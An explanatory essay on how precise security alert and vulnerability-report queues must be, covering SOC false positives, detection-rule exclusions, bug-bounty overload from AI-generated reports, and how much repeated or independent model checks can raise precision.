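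The interviews suggest most directly that participants did not complain about false positives because they had tuned them out. Every participant did this by hand, and one manager described the team as "pretty good at figuring false positives out and fixing them". Another warned that anyone could eliminate all false positives, but only by missing some real attacks. Tuning can make the queue bearable without making the SOC any better at finding attacks. The interviewees may also not have counted benign triggers as false positives, or they may have come from calmer teams, since only 18 of the 57 people Kokulu and colleagues approached agreed to a 45-minute interview.

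It is harder to show that false alarms cause burnout. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of SOC staff, says that earlier research, except for Kokulu and colleagues', attributes burnout to workload, poor support from managers and the volume of false positives. These causes occur together. A badly run SOC probably has both too few staff and too many bad rules. Interviews can't show how much of the exhaustion would remain if the rules improved, and the experiments are too short to measure it.

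### The exceptions that stay

Tuning usually means adding an exclusion, a condition under which a detection rule does not raise an alert. Companies keep their rules secret, so Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules that many organisations use or build on. Across nine years and 8,234 changes to rule logic, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years after they were added.

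These counts come from a program that compares versions of each rule. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand, and 83% of the flagged additions he could judge were genuine. The messages attached to the changes suggest why people made them. About 31% of the matched messages for new exclusions mentioned false positives, noise or legitimate activity, compared with 3% of those for changes that neither added nor removed exclusions.

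One rule raises an alert when a program loads a Windows component that manages backup copies of files, as ransomware often does just before it encrypts a disk. Ordinary backup software loads it too. By 2026 the rule had gained 27 exclusions. Of these, 24 were still in force, and the other three had only been written differently. In October 2022 the maintainers exempted every program in Windows's standard folders for installed software, and added a comment asking users to replace the exemption with a list of the exact programs they run. The exemption was still there three and a half years later.

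Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest, but have not tested, that analysts review a rule when it raises an alert that annoys them, and that once an exclusion stops the alert, nothing prompts anyone to ask whether it is still needed. Consistent with this, about three quarters of the removals happened within a year. Removing an exclusion also requires knowing why someone added it. Analysts who can recognise a harmless alert but can't explain it, like many of those in Moosmann and colleagues' study, would struggle to decide how wide an exclusion should be, or to leave a useful note for whoever reviews it later.

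Some exclusions are safe, such as an exemption for one program in a protected folder, which gains an attacker little because writing there already requires high privileges. But a program without special privileges could meet 64% of the file-path conditions in these exclusions if the attacker chose a suitable file name, and the rules are public. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran did not look for attacks that had used these gaps, but they cite an earlier experiment in which researchers evaded nearly half of a set of widely used rules in a live company network. SigmaHQ's maintainers serve many organisations, so a single SOC might narrow its own rules more carefully.

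The maintainers were no quicker to revisit the exclusions that mattered most, those that narrowed the collection's only rule for a particular attack technique. Of these 71 exclusions, 63 were still in force. As a group, they lasted about as long as exclusions where other rules covered the same technique, although 71 is a small group in which to detect a difference.

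## How precise must a review queue be?

Teams tune their rules until the queue is bearable, but they reach that point at different levels of precision. The lowest acceptable precision depends on the cost of a review relative to the value of a real find, how many reviews the team can do in a day, and how many false reports people will tolerate before they stop taking the rest seriously. For the same queue, these three criteria can give minimums that differ by a factor of thousands.

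### What a review costs and what a find is worth

Suppose that one review costs c and one real find saves V. Reviewing an item from a queue with precision p then saves pV on average, so the review pays for itself when

$$p > \frac{c}{V}$$

If checking a finding takes an engineer 45 minutes, at a cost of 75 dollars, and a real finding saves 750 dollars, the queue is worth reviewing when its precision is above 10%. If a real finding would prevent a loss of 7.5 million dollars, a precision above 1 in 100,000 is enough. A queue can therefore be worth reviewing even if almost all of its findings are false, as long as the real ones would prevent catastrophic attacks.

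V is the loss that the review prevents, which can be much smaller than the damage the attack does. If the intruder has already copied the data, or another tool would raise the alarm an hour later, finding the attack prevents little loss. The reviewer also has to recognise the real item. The analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study recognised real threats in 19 of 24 decisions, and a miss rate like that raises the required precision by about a quarter.

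It also matters whether V is counted per alert or per attack. At NCSA, about 1 in 7,100 of the alerts left after automatic blocking came from a successful attack. If an analyst paid 60 dollars an hour reviews 12 alerts an hour, each review costs 5 dollars, and finding one of these alerts costs about 35,500 dollars. Finding an attack costs far more, because nearly all of these alerts came from a single break-in and the period had only three successful attacks. Reviewing every alert therefore takes about 2.6 million reviews, or 13 million dollars, per successful attack.

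A queue can meet the required precision as a whole even if some of its items fall short of it. Suppose the required precision is 5%, and a queue has ten items that each have a 50% chance of being real and 90 that each have a 1% chance. On average, about six of the 100 will be real, so the queue passes. But the 90 weaker items are each well below 5%, and a tool that ranked its findings by likelihood would let the reviewer stop after the first ten.

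### What a team can get through

A review can be worth doing and still not happen because nobody has time for it. A reviewer who spends 45 minutes on each item gets through ten in a 7.5-hour day. The number of real items among them is the number of reviews times the precision, which is one a day at 10% precision and nine at 90%. The last column of the table adds the time to fix each real item, using an invented figure of three hours.

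| Precision | Reviews per real item | Review time per real item | Real items per day | Real items per day, with fixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 75 hours | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 10 | 7.5 hours | 1 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 hours | 5 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 50 minutes | 9 | 2.0 |

Raising precision saves the most review time when precision is low. Going from 1% to 10% saves more than 67 hours per real item, while going from 50% to 90% saves 40 minutes. If the same people also fix what they find, the second improvement barely changes their output.

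Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* (2026) describes a load close to one reviewer's limit. The software company's bug bounty received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, and a senior security engineer typically spends 30 to 60 minutes on each. At 45 minutes each, the reports would take about 1,040 hours to review. Over some 130 working days, nearly 11 reports would arrive each day, slightly more than the 10 one person can review, so that person would be about 90 reports behind after six months. At the earlier rate of 600 to 850 reports a year, the same work would have taken between a quarter and a third of one person's time.

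Most of this review effort goes on reports that Elastic closes as informative or not applicable, so the company built an AI agent to do the first review. Elastic accepts fewer than 10% of reports for some types of vulnerability and more than 50% for others. At a 5% acceptance rate, an engineer spends 15 hours on review for each accepted report, compared with an hour and a half at 50%.

When most reports are good, most of the work is in fixing real flaws, and even a perfect filter would not remove it. Stenberg (2026) wrote in May, in *The pressure*, that reports to curl were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and were of higher quality than ever. For each real flaw, Stenberg had to verify the claim, judge its severity, write a patch, find when the flaw entered the code, write a public advisory, and correspond with the reporter and the rest of the team. Twelve confirmed vulnerabilities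 were awaiting publication, a record for the project, with about half the release cycle still to go. Stenberg was already working 50 hours a week or more, and now spent almost every day on security reports.

The capacity calculation assumes that more items are waiting than anyone can review. Once a filter has cut the queue to less than a day's work, higher precision saves time but doesn't increase the number of real finds, which then depends on the filter's recall. For example, a filter that passed one item a day, always a real one, would have perfect precision, but the reviewer would still handle only one real item a day, the same as at 10% precision.

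### When people stop believing the queue

Axelsson's calculation allowed about half of all alarms to be false, a limit taken from studies of plant control. Axelsson thought even that was probably too generous, and that the number of alarms mattered as well as the share that were false. If half were false, three alarms a day might be tolerable, but 100 clearly would not be.

Later experiments don't support a fixed limit of 50% false alarms. In Manzey and colleagues' simulated plant, people kept checking alarms when 90% were false and each check took eight seconds. Layman and Roden's volunteers judged alerts about as well when 86% were false as when 50% were. Both tasks were short, so they don't show how long people would keep this up.

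Companies that build static analysis tools, which search source code for bugs without running it, have seen developers lose patience with false positives over the years. *Tricorder* (2015), by Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, describes the system that runs such tools on Google's code and gives the company's limits on false positives. A check that stops a program from building must have essentially none, while one that comments on a change during a colleague's review must stay under 10%. Google tolerates more in results that a dedicated cleanup team sifts through.

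Google counts any report that the developer chooses not to act on as an "effective false positive". This includes correct warnings that nobody fixes, but not incorrect ones that lead to a worthwhile cleanup. A 10% limit on this measure will usually be stricter than a 10% limit on the share of reports that are false.

To enforce the limit, Google put buttons beside each comment and measured "Not useful" clicks as a share of all clicks on that button and the two that request or apply a fix. An analyser that reaches 10% goes on probation, and above 25% Google may switch it off. The rate for all analysers together was about 5% in late 2014. But on an average day the system produced 93,000 findings, and developers clicked only 716 times to request a fix and 48 times on "Not useful". Most of the findings without clicks were on lines the developer had not changed, and the system normally hides those.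 Google could not measure how many of the rest anyone had read. If developers skipped many of them without clicking, the effective false positive rate was well above 5%.

Coverity, a commercial static analysis tool, had a looser limit. Its developers aimed to keep the share of false reports below 20% in their stable checks and found that a share above 30% easily led users to ignore the tool and miss true bugs among the false ones. People who no longer trusted the tool also labelled complicated true reports as false, which lowered their trust further. The first few reports mattered most, because a new user who saw about three false ones in a row was likely to dismiss the tool.

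Developers can lose trust in a tool even when it is right. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) describes a check that developers complained about roughly once a week, thinking it was wrong. Each time, the check was right and the developer had misunderstood how the function worked. The complaints stopped when Google reworded the message.

None of these companies varied only the share of false findings to see when people gave up on the tool. Google had earlier tried three times to introduce the FindBugs tool, and false positives were only one of the problems. The first attempt put the results on a separate web page that developers rarely visited. Tricorder later delivered results within minutes, where developers were already looking, and often attached a fix. The 10% limit evidently worked in that setting, but a looser one might have worked too. Developers can also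 ignore a tool at little risk, whereas a SOC analyst who ignores one may miss an intrusion.

### Who bears the cost of a false report

A false report is far more disruptive at three in the morning than during a shift. Ewaschuk's *My Philosophy on Alerting* draws on seven years of being on call for Google's services, where a page (an urgent message to a particular person's phone) could arrive at any hour. Ewaschuk considers a rule broken if fewer than half of its alerts are accurate, and thinks a rule that is wrong even 10% of the time deserves another look. People can respond with urgency only a few times a day, so problems that can wait belong in a ticket or a daily report that someone is assigned to check. This advice is based on one engineer's experience with outages, not attacks.

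For pages, the usual alternative to waking someone is to let them look in the morning, so the cost in the formula becomes the extra cost of waking them, and the value becomes the extra damage that waiting would allow. If a night call costs 400 dollars more than a morning look and waiting would add 800 dollars of damage, paging is worthwhile only if precision is above 50%, the same as Ewaschuk's limit. If ransomware could spread overnight and add 400,000 dollars of damage, 0.1% is enough. But at that precision, 999 of every 1,000 pages would be false alarms, and people would stop responding long before a real attack. A team that needs to catch such attacks can pay for a night shift, which makes each false alert cheaper, or check alerts further before paging anyone.

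In a daily SOC queue, each false alert takes a few minutes of paid staff time, and the first limit is usually how many alerts the staff can review. At 12 alerts an hour, NCSA's nine people could review about 810 a day, so a filter would have to remove 94% of the alerts for them to keep up. Even if it removed no real ones, precision would rise only to about 1 in 420, far below the level at which Axelsson expected people to keep believing the alerts.

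False reports take up the time of volunteers who maintain free software. In July 2025, Stenberg estimated that each report to curl occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for half an hour each, and sometimes for as long as three hours. At half an hour each, that is 1.5 to 2 hours of work per report. With about 5% of reports genuine, the team had to put in at least 30 to 40 hours of review for each real vulnerability, not counting the time to fix it, compared with 10 to 13 hours at 15%. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, so one long report could use up all of it.

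Senders can profit at a much lower precision. By then curl had paid over 90,000 dollars for 81 vulnerabilities, or about 1,100 dollars each. If a language model can write a report for one dollar, sending reports is profitable even when only 1 in 1,000 is real. At that rate, curl's team would spend at least 1,500 hours on each real flaw. Reports this cheap can therefore ruin a queue even when every sender acts sensibly, and a bounty makes the problem worse.

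GitHub's Security Lab, which uses AI agents to search other people's software for flaws, checks the agents' findings itself. According to its researcher Peter Stöckli in Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, a person validates every finding before it goes to a maintainer, filters out most of the less serious ones, and includes a demonstration of the flaw. Stöckli put the share of reports that lead to a fix at 95%. The share of the agents' findings that are correct can be much lower than that without burdening maintainers, since the lab's staff discard the false ones. Volunteer maintainers, who didn't choose this work, need a stricter limit on false findings than the lab's paid researchers, who did.

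### True reports that still use up review time

When a review queue contains duplicates, its precision can be much higher than the share of reports that describe a new flaw. Suppose 90% of reports are accurate and three people report each real flaw. Nine of every ten reports are then accurate, and those nine describe three flaws. Precision is 90%, but only 30% of the reports describe a new flaw.

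The duplicates that Torvalds complained about pile up partly because the Linux security mailing list is private. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*, people who find a flaw can't see whether someone has already reported it, and maintainers spend their time sorting duplicates and pointing people to fixes from weeks earlier. Torvalds wants people to report bugs found with AI tools publicly to the responsible developers. In the kernel's new guidance, quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*, the developer Willy Tarreau explains that such findings "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers". A public report at least lets the next person check before reporting the same bug.

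Other true reports describe things that don't matter. People tell Elastic that its source code or version numbers are visible, but its products are open source, so anyone can already read them. About 40% of its reports of denial of service (attacks that make a system unavailable) describe sending thousands of requests at once. That would overwhelm a server, but Elastic's rules exclude it.

In May 2009, hundreds of Google engineers spent a week on FindBugs warnings. Of the 3,954 warnings they reviewed, 44% led to a bug report, but the engineers fixed only 16%. They therefore reviewed a little over two warnings for each one that led to a bug report, and more than six for each one they fixed.

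Curl's experience with Anthropic's OSS Scanner shows that even accurate findings can strain a project's goodwill. The scanner easily met Coverity's standard, since 91% of its findings were genuine problems of some kind. But the maintainers rated all the confirmed vulnerabilities as low severity, and Stenberg noted that the findings tended to be theoretical problems that no user had run into. He entered the reports over several days to spare the team, and eleven problems were still unfixed when he wrote about them. He thought the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

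Long reports make these problems worse because they take more effort to review. Stenberg complained that the scanner's reports were far too long even for simple problems, and that human reports were still much better in this respect. A commenter on his May post, who had worked on the kernel's guidance, said such reports list catastrophic consequences that would follow only if four or five conditions held, and that their alarming tone makes them hard to put aside until later. The commenter suggested that reporters start with a short summary, leave out speculation and always propose a patch. These changes lower c in the formula, so a project could accept a lower precision for the same effort.

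## How much can a second check raise precision?

A team that can't reduce the effort each review takes can add another check between the tool and the reviewer. Passing the check multiplies a finding's odds of being real by the check's likelihood ratio, just as an alert does for an event.

In a queue with 20% precision, the odds that a finding is real are 1 to 4. Raising precision to 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, takes a check that keeps real findings at 36 times the rate of false ones, such as one that keeps 90% of the real findings and 2.5% of the false ones. If 1 item in 10,000 is real, reaching 50% precision takes a ratio of about 10,000, so a check that keeps 90% of the real items can pass only 9 of every 100,000 false ones.

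| Precision before the check | Ratio needed for 50% | Ratio needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10,000 | about 90,000 |
| 1% | 99 | 891 |
| 10% | 9 | 81 |
| 20% | 4 | 36 |

Several checks in a row seem to offer an easy way to reach such numbers, because their ratios multiply:

$$\text{odds after } n \text{ checks} = \text{odds before} \times L_1 \times L_2 \times \dots \times L_n$$

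Two checks with a ratio of 6 each would give a combined ratio of 36, and four with a ratio of 10 each would give 10,000. *Derivation of Generalized Equations for the Predictive Value of Sequential Screening Tests* (2020) shows that precision approaches 100% as a case passes more independent tests.

The multiplication is valid only if the checks are conditionally independent. Among false findings, passing one check must not make a finding any likelier to pass the next, and the same must hold among real findings. *Bayes' Theorem under Conditional Independence* (2020) warns students not to confuse this condition with ordinary independence. Two good checks will often agree simply because both pass real findings, and this does not make the multiplication invalid.

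### Mistakes that repeat

Suppose a tool reports 1,000 findings, of which 100 are real, and a check keeps 90% of the real findings and 10% of the false ones. The check passes 90 real and 90 false findings, so precision rises from 10% to 50%. If a second check has the same error rates and errs independently of the first, it keeps 81 real findings and 9 false ones, for a precision of 90%.

Now suppose that half of the 900 false findings rest on a mistake the model makes every time. It may, for example, wrongly classify a certain library function as leaving dangerous input unfiltered. Those 450 findings pass every check the model makes, and the other 450 still pass 10% of the time. After one pass, 90 real and 495 false findings remain, a precision of about 15%. A second pass leaves 81 real and about 455 false, still about 15%. Even a check that kept every real finding and rejected all the other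 false ones would leave 100 real findings among 550, or about 18%.

More generally, if a share s of the false findings always passes, the combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/s, however many checks are run. In the example, s is one half, so the limit is 2. For the alerts left over at NCSA, reaching 50% precision takes a ratio of about 7,100, which is possible only if fewer than 1 in 7,100 of the false alerts always pass.

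Measuring a single pass does not reveal s. Suppose the check accepts 90 of the 900 false findings, as in the first case, but would accept 45 of those 90 every time. Precision is still 50% after the first pass, but the second raises it to about 63% instead of 90%, and no number of further passes can raise it above 69%.

Medicine has data on what happens when the same test is repeated. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, use records of patients who took a stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test was positive for 9 of the 10 patients with cancer and 129 of the 1,299 without it, a likelihood ratio of about 9. If the second test's errors had been independent of the first's, a patient with two positive results would have had about a 39% chance of cancer. But 8 of the 9 true positives and 63 of the 129 false positives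 tested positive again, so the second test's ratio was only about 1.8, and 11% of the patients with two positive results had cancer. The ratios are rough because there were only ten cancer cases, but 63 repeated false positives is far more than the 13 or so expected if the errors were independent.

A language model can repeat its mistakes when it checks its own work, because its training and gaps in knowledge are the same on every pass. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six AI models answered questions about medical images and then judged wrong answers without being told which model had given them. All six were more likely to accept their own mistakes than those of the other models. When the researchers hid the proposed answer and had the model solve the question again, the result matched the original mistake in 79% of cases, so the model wasn't just being swayed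 by the proposed answer. To solve the question again, the model has to make out the same detail in the image that it misread before. The models were fairly small and the images were medical, so the 79% is not an estimate for security findings.

### What each pass costs in recall

Every pass also rejects some real findings. If each pass independently keeps 90% of them, 81% survive two passes, 73% survive three and 59% survive five. These are percentages of what the tool first found, so a tool that finds 60% of the flaws in a program would end up with 49% after two passes.

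In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) measured this loss on a company's production code. They ran 24 combinations of AI model and scanning software and had each model re-examine its own findings in a separate session. Of the 1,232 reports the models rejected, 680 were later judged real, but many of these duplicated a problem that the model had kept elsewhere in the same run. After removing duplicates, the researchers found that the models had kept 3,979 confirmed problems and rejected 455, a loss of about 10%. The best filtering agent in *Sifting the Noise* (2026) lost more, dismissing 22% of real vulnerabilities.

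Repeated passes lose the most real findings when they are independent. If the same model always misjudges the same 10% of real findings, the first pass loses them and later passes lose no more. A second pass that largely repeats the first one's judgments therefore removes few false findings and loses few real ones, so it mostly wastes computing time.

Whether a loss of this size matters depends on the reviewers. Someone who handles ten findings a day would need 100 days to review all 1,000 in the example and find the 100 real ones. After two independent passes, the same person would find 81 in nine days. But a SOC looking for a single intruder may be unable to accept a one-in-five chance of discarding the only alert that matters. If the tool moves rejected findings to the bottom of the queue instead of deleting them, a reviewer with spare time can still reach them.

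### Voting over repeated runs

A team can also run the same check several times and combine the verdicts. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) gives formulas for requiring every test to be positive, requiring at least one positive, and following the majority. With three independent checks that each keep a share t of the real findings, a majority vote keeps 3t² − 2t³ of them. The same formula applies to false findings, with t as the share of those that each check keeps. The three rules compare as follows for the 1,000 findings above.

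| Rule | Real findings kept | Precision if checks are independent | Precision if half the false findings always pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90 | 50% | 15% |
| Three checks, any passes | 100 | 29% | 15% |
| Three checks, majority passes | 97 | 79% | 17% |
| Three checks, all pass | 73 | 99% | 14% |

If the checks are independent, a majority vote beats a single check on both recall and precision. Requiring all three checks to pass raises precision further but loses more than a quarter of the real findings. If the checks repeat the same mistakes, precision stays under the 18% ceiling with every rule, and the strictest rule does worst because it removes real findings while keeping the false ones that pass every check.

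How well voting over a model's findings works depends on how much they vary from run to run. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, scanned ten small web applications five times with each of five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers work for Snyk, which sells a conventional code scanner, and they used that scanner's findings as the reference. The models produced 158 distinct findings that matched the reference, and 134 of these appeared in all five runs. They also produced 161 that did not match, of which 22 appeared in all five runs and 80 appeared just once. Keeping only the findings that appeared in every run would retain 85% of the matched findings and 14% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 6.

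That is a useful filter, but the 22 show its limit. If every unmatched finding had been equally likely to appear on each run, only about two would have appeared all five times. One false finding came up in all 25 runs on its application, across all five configurations. The models reported an SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a program's input, but the function only printed the query and returned an empty list, so no attack was possible. In another application, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection that Snyk's scanner had missed and that was probably real. Counting votes could not separate the real flaw from the false one, because both appeared in every run. Since the scanner can miss real flaws, the ratio of 6 measures agreement with the scanner, not with the truth.

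*The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a scanner that checks code for flaws like those fixed in the past. In ten runs on the same version of Pillow, a Python image library, 93.1% of 8,115 candidates got the same verdict every time. Voting across the runs could change the result for only the remaining 7%. Many of the constant verdicts were presumably correct, but voting cannot fix any that were wrong. It may also discard real flaws that a model notices only occasionally. The ten runs together found four of five vulnerabilities, but a typical run found just one.

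### Making the second check different

A team can try to avoid shared mistakes by starting a new session, switching to another model, giving the check new evidence, or using a test that involves no AI. A new session removes the conversation that led the model to its finding. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), researchers planted faults in software services that an AI model had written. A checker in a fresh session caught more of those faults than the builder's own tests did. But a fresh session doesn't change the model's knowledge. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts and asked several models to find them. Two reviews by the same model in separate fresh sessions shared about 52% of the errors they found. The overlap between a fresh session and a review in the original conversation was no lower, at about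 60%, so there was no sign that a new session changed which errors the model found.

Switching to a different model lowered the overlap to between 37% and 46%. One review by the model that had produced the material, plus one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, found 57% of the planted errors, compared with 43% for two reviews by the original model. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, with no significant difference, so some of the gain may come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. A lightweight model from another company did no better than the original. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, switching to another provider's model made the checker worse. The checker built on the original model did better on 13 faults, the two tied on 33, and the other provider's did better on none.

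Models from different companies also share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even across companies, which makes it harder to find an independent checker for the best models. Polling many models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right and the best single model got 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar limit with rough numerical estimates. If the models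 had erred independently, averaging 14 or 15 of them would have cut their systematic error by a factor of almost four, but on three of the four sets of questions it cut the error by 4% or less.

Mixed teams of models may work better in security investigations. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) had five models pick out the traces of an attack in system records, and most of the false positives came from only one or two of them. This does not contradict the other results, because a multiple-choice question offers only a few ways to be wrong, whereas an investigator can wrongly flag any of thousands of records. But the result applies more to voting, where each model searches on its own, than to checking. A checker sees the finding together with an argument for it, and may accept a claim it would not have made itself.

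New evidence can help even when the same model does the checking. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that a checker can look up a source or redo a calculation to test a specific claim. The model had the same tools when it produced the claim, but no particular reason to use them on that claim. The checker can also compare several attempts at the same task and investigate where they disagree.

Gains from such checks are often modest and hard to confirm. *ABSENTIA* (2026) describes a tool that looks for web pages with missing permission checks and then tries to disprove each of its own findings. This second step raised precision from 40.5% to 50.8%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, with almost no loss of recall. However, another model had decided which findings were real. When a security reviewer judged a sample without seeing that model's verdicts, the reviewer confirmed 42% of ABSENTIA's findings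 and 43% of those from a comparison version, compared with the model's figures of 50% and 43%. A model that judges findings can make the same mistakes as the model it evaluates, so a check can appear to work better than it does.

A test that doesn't use AI can fail in quite different ways from a model. The most direct is to run the attack and see whether it succeeds. Another is a conventional scanner. Snyk's scanner correctly did not flag the harmless function that every Claude run had reported. But it also missed the SQL injection that was probably real, so a team that kept only the findings Snyk also flagged would have lost that one. If the checks' errors are independent, their ratios multiply, but each check still needs a good ratio of its own.

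### Grouped alerts or single cases

Scanners often bundle many detections into one alert so that people have less to read. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, argue that this bundling limits what any later check can achieve. If a check rejects an alert that contains ten real cases and four false ones, it loses all ten real cases, and if it accepts the alert, it keeps all four false ones. Write f_j and p_j for the numbers of false and real cases in alert j, and let x_j be 1 if the check rejects that alert and 0 if it keeps it. Then

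$$\text{false cases removed} = \sum_j x_j f_j, \qquad \text{real cases lost} = \sum_j x_j p_j$$

and the check can choose only the x_j. A check that judges each case separately can reproduce any of these outcomes by giving every case in an alert the same verdict. It can also reach outcomes that are impossible for whole alerts. This shows what is possible, and a poor model may still judge single cases badly.

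The researchers tested the idea on two web applications built with deliberate security holes for training. Burp Suite, a commercial scanner that sends test attacks to a running website, flagged 91 of 200 prepared cases, of which 70 were real and 21 false. It grouped the flagged cases into about 30 alerts, and all 21 false cases were in about five alerts that also contained real ones. Language models then judged the results.

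| Stage | Real cases kept | False cases kept | Precision | Likelihood ratio of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner alone | 70 | 21 | 77% | none |
| Best check of whole alerts | 45 | 12 | 79% | 1.1 |
| Best check of single cases | 54 | 11 | 83% | 1.5 |

The check of single cases re-sent each web request and gave the model the new reply. It kept nine more real cases than the check of whole alerts but removed only one more false case (10 of 21, compared with 9). Because there were so few false cases, the confidence interval for the share removed is wide, from 19% to 76%. Fresh evidence also mattered, since the model removed only 7 false cases when it used the scanner's saved replies.

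ZAP, a free scanner that groups its alerts differently, shows the limit more clearly. Of its 27 false cases, 26 were in seven groups that each held between 4 and 19 real ones, so no check of whole groups could remove any of those 26 without losing real cases or usable evidence. Judging each case separately removed 8 false cases and kept 48 of the 55 real ones, which raised precision from 67% to 72%.

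Even a likelihood ratio of 1.5 is far from the 36 needed to go from 20% to 90%, and reaching it in the Burp test meant discarding 16 of the 70 real cases. Grouping explains only part of the shortfall. All ten false cases that the single-case check removed were supposed SQL injections, but it also discarded 13 of the 18 real ones. Database error messages look much the same in real and false cases. The check removed none of the four false reports of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script in a page that other people open, even when Sun and colleagues tried several versions of the prompt. The model saw only the text of the page, and finding out whether a script runs requires opening the page in a browser.

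## Can a language model tell which of its own findings are false by rereading them?

Asking a language model whether a finding is true takes less work than any other way of checking it. The model gets the finding and some of the code, and answers yes or no. The code isn't run, so the check is limited to what the model can work out by reading.

*Sifting the Noise* gives an example from the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of small Java programs for testing scanners. One program stores a harmless fixed value in a table under one name and a value from a visitor's web request under another. It then fetches the harmless value and passes it to a system command. Two popular scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, wrongly report that a visitor could inject a command. They detect that outside input enters the table and that a value from the table reaches the command, but they don't distinguish between the two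 entries.

A model can reread a finding in four main ways. The simplest is to ask the model that made the finding whether it is sure, with its earlier argument still in the conversation. A stricter way is to start a fresh session and tell the model to disprove the finding, for example by looking for a filter or permission check that would stop the attack. A third way is to give that task to a different model. The most thorough is to use an agent that can search the project, open other files and do small calculations before it answers.

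Any of these might correctly reject the finding in the example above, because one file contains all the evidence needed. In another program from the collection, a dangerous value seems to come from a visitor, and only a helper class in a separate file shows that it is always the word "bar". A model that saw just the first file called the finding real with high confidence, while an agent that opened the other files correctly rejected it.

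### Cloudflare's pipeline

Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes how the company, which carries and protects web traffic, combines several of these checks. A harness is the program around a model that assigns tasks, stores results and controls what happens next.

Three agents read a code repository and describe its parts and the ways an attacker might get in. Other agents, called hunters, then search for one class of attack each. Before filing a finding, a hunter must state who the attacker is and which boundary the flaw lets that attacker cross. This requirement removes empty findings, such as a report that someone with permission to write to a database can write to it.

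Ordinary code then confirms that the files the finding cites exist, and a separate agent, the validator, tries to disprove the attack. The validator can't file findings of its own. Cloudflare doesn't let hunters judge their own work because it expects them to approve everything. Surviving findings go to a second system that runs on a different model, where one agent merges duplicates and another checks configuration files, internal documentation and past tickets to decide whether an attacker could reach the flaw in the live service.

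By June 2026 the hunters had produced 20,799 candidates, of which 12,057 (58%) survived validation. The other 42% included duplicates and findings that needed a person to reproduce them, so not all of them were false. The validator's rejection rate fell from 40% to 11% over time, which Cloudflare attributed to better information from the first agents.

The second system also took in findings from another harness, for a total of 13,841. It merged 5,442 as duplicates and set aside 1,154 as low-risk or filed against the wrong code, leaving 7,245 for engineers. The different model removed about 14% of the findings that weren't duplicates, and some of the ones it removed were real but unimportant.

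These counts show how much Cloudflare filtered out, but not how many of the 7,245 were real. Cloudflare also requires a working demonstration of each confirmed flaw, so rereading alone doesn't explain the result. It declines to estimate recall, because nobody knows how many flaws its code contains. A single run of an earlier, simpler version found only about half the bugs that several runs found together.

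### Tools that already recheck their findings

Other tools with a built-in recheck still report mostly false findings. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, ran 11 tools on 24 open-source projects or parts of projects. They sampled 6,442 warnings, up to 300 per tool and project, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, classed 5,896 (92%) as false. People checked 621 of its verdicts and found 94% correct.

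Three of the tools had a language model re-examine suspicious paths through the code before reporting them. With the models their developers had originally used, 93% of RepoAudit's warnings on C and C++ projects were false. On Java projects, 98% of IRIS's warnings and all 15 of LLMDFA's were false. The study did not test the tools with the rechecks turned off, so they might have been worse without them.

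Across all the tools, about 63% of the false findings came from misjudging what a particular point in the code does, and another 15% from losing track of the code's behaviour across function calls. A model that rereads a finding with the same incomplete code and the same wrong label has little chance of noticing either mistake, which may explain why rereading helped so little.

These tools still performed poorly with newer models. After Li and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5 with GPT-5.4 in RepoAudit, 95% of its warnings were still false. In their test on 105 known flaws, switching IRIS from GPT-4 to GPT-5.4 cut its warnings from 801 to 443, but also cut the number of flaws it found from 43 to 33.

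General coding agents, which decide for themselves what to read, did better. When Codex ran on GPT-5.4, 2 of its 22 warnings on C and C++ projects were false, as were 7 of 22 on Java projects. With the same model, 95% of RepoAudit's warnings were false. Anthropic's Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had more false warnings than Codex, with 40 of 54 on C and C++ projects and 63 of 77 on Java projects. But it found 82% of the known Java flaws, compared with 64% for Codex. Both found about 60% of the known flaws in C and C++.

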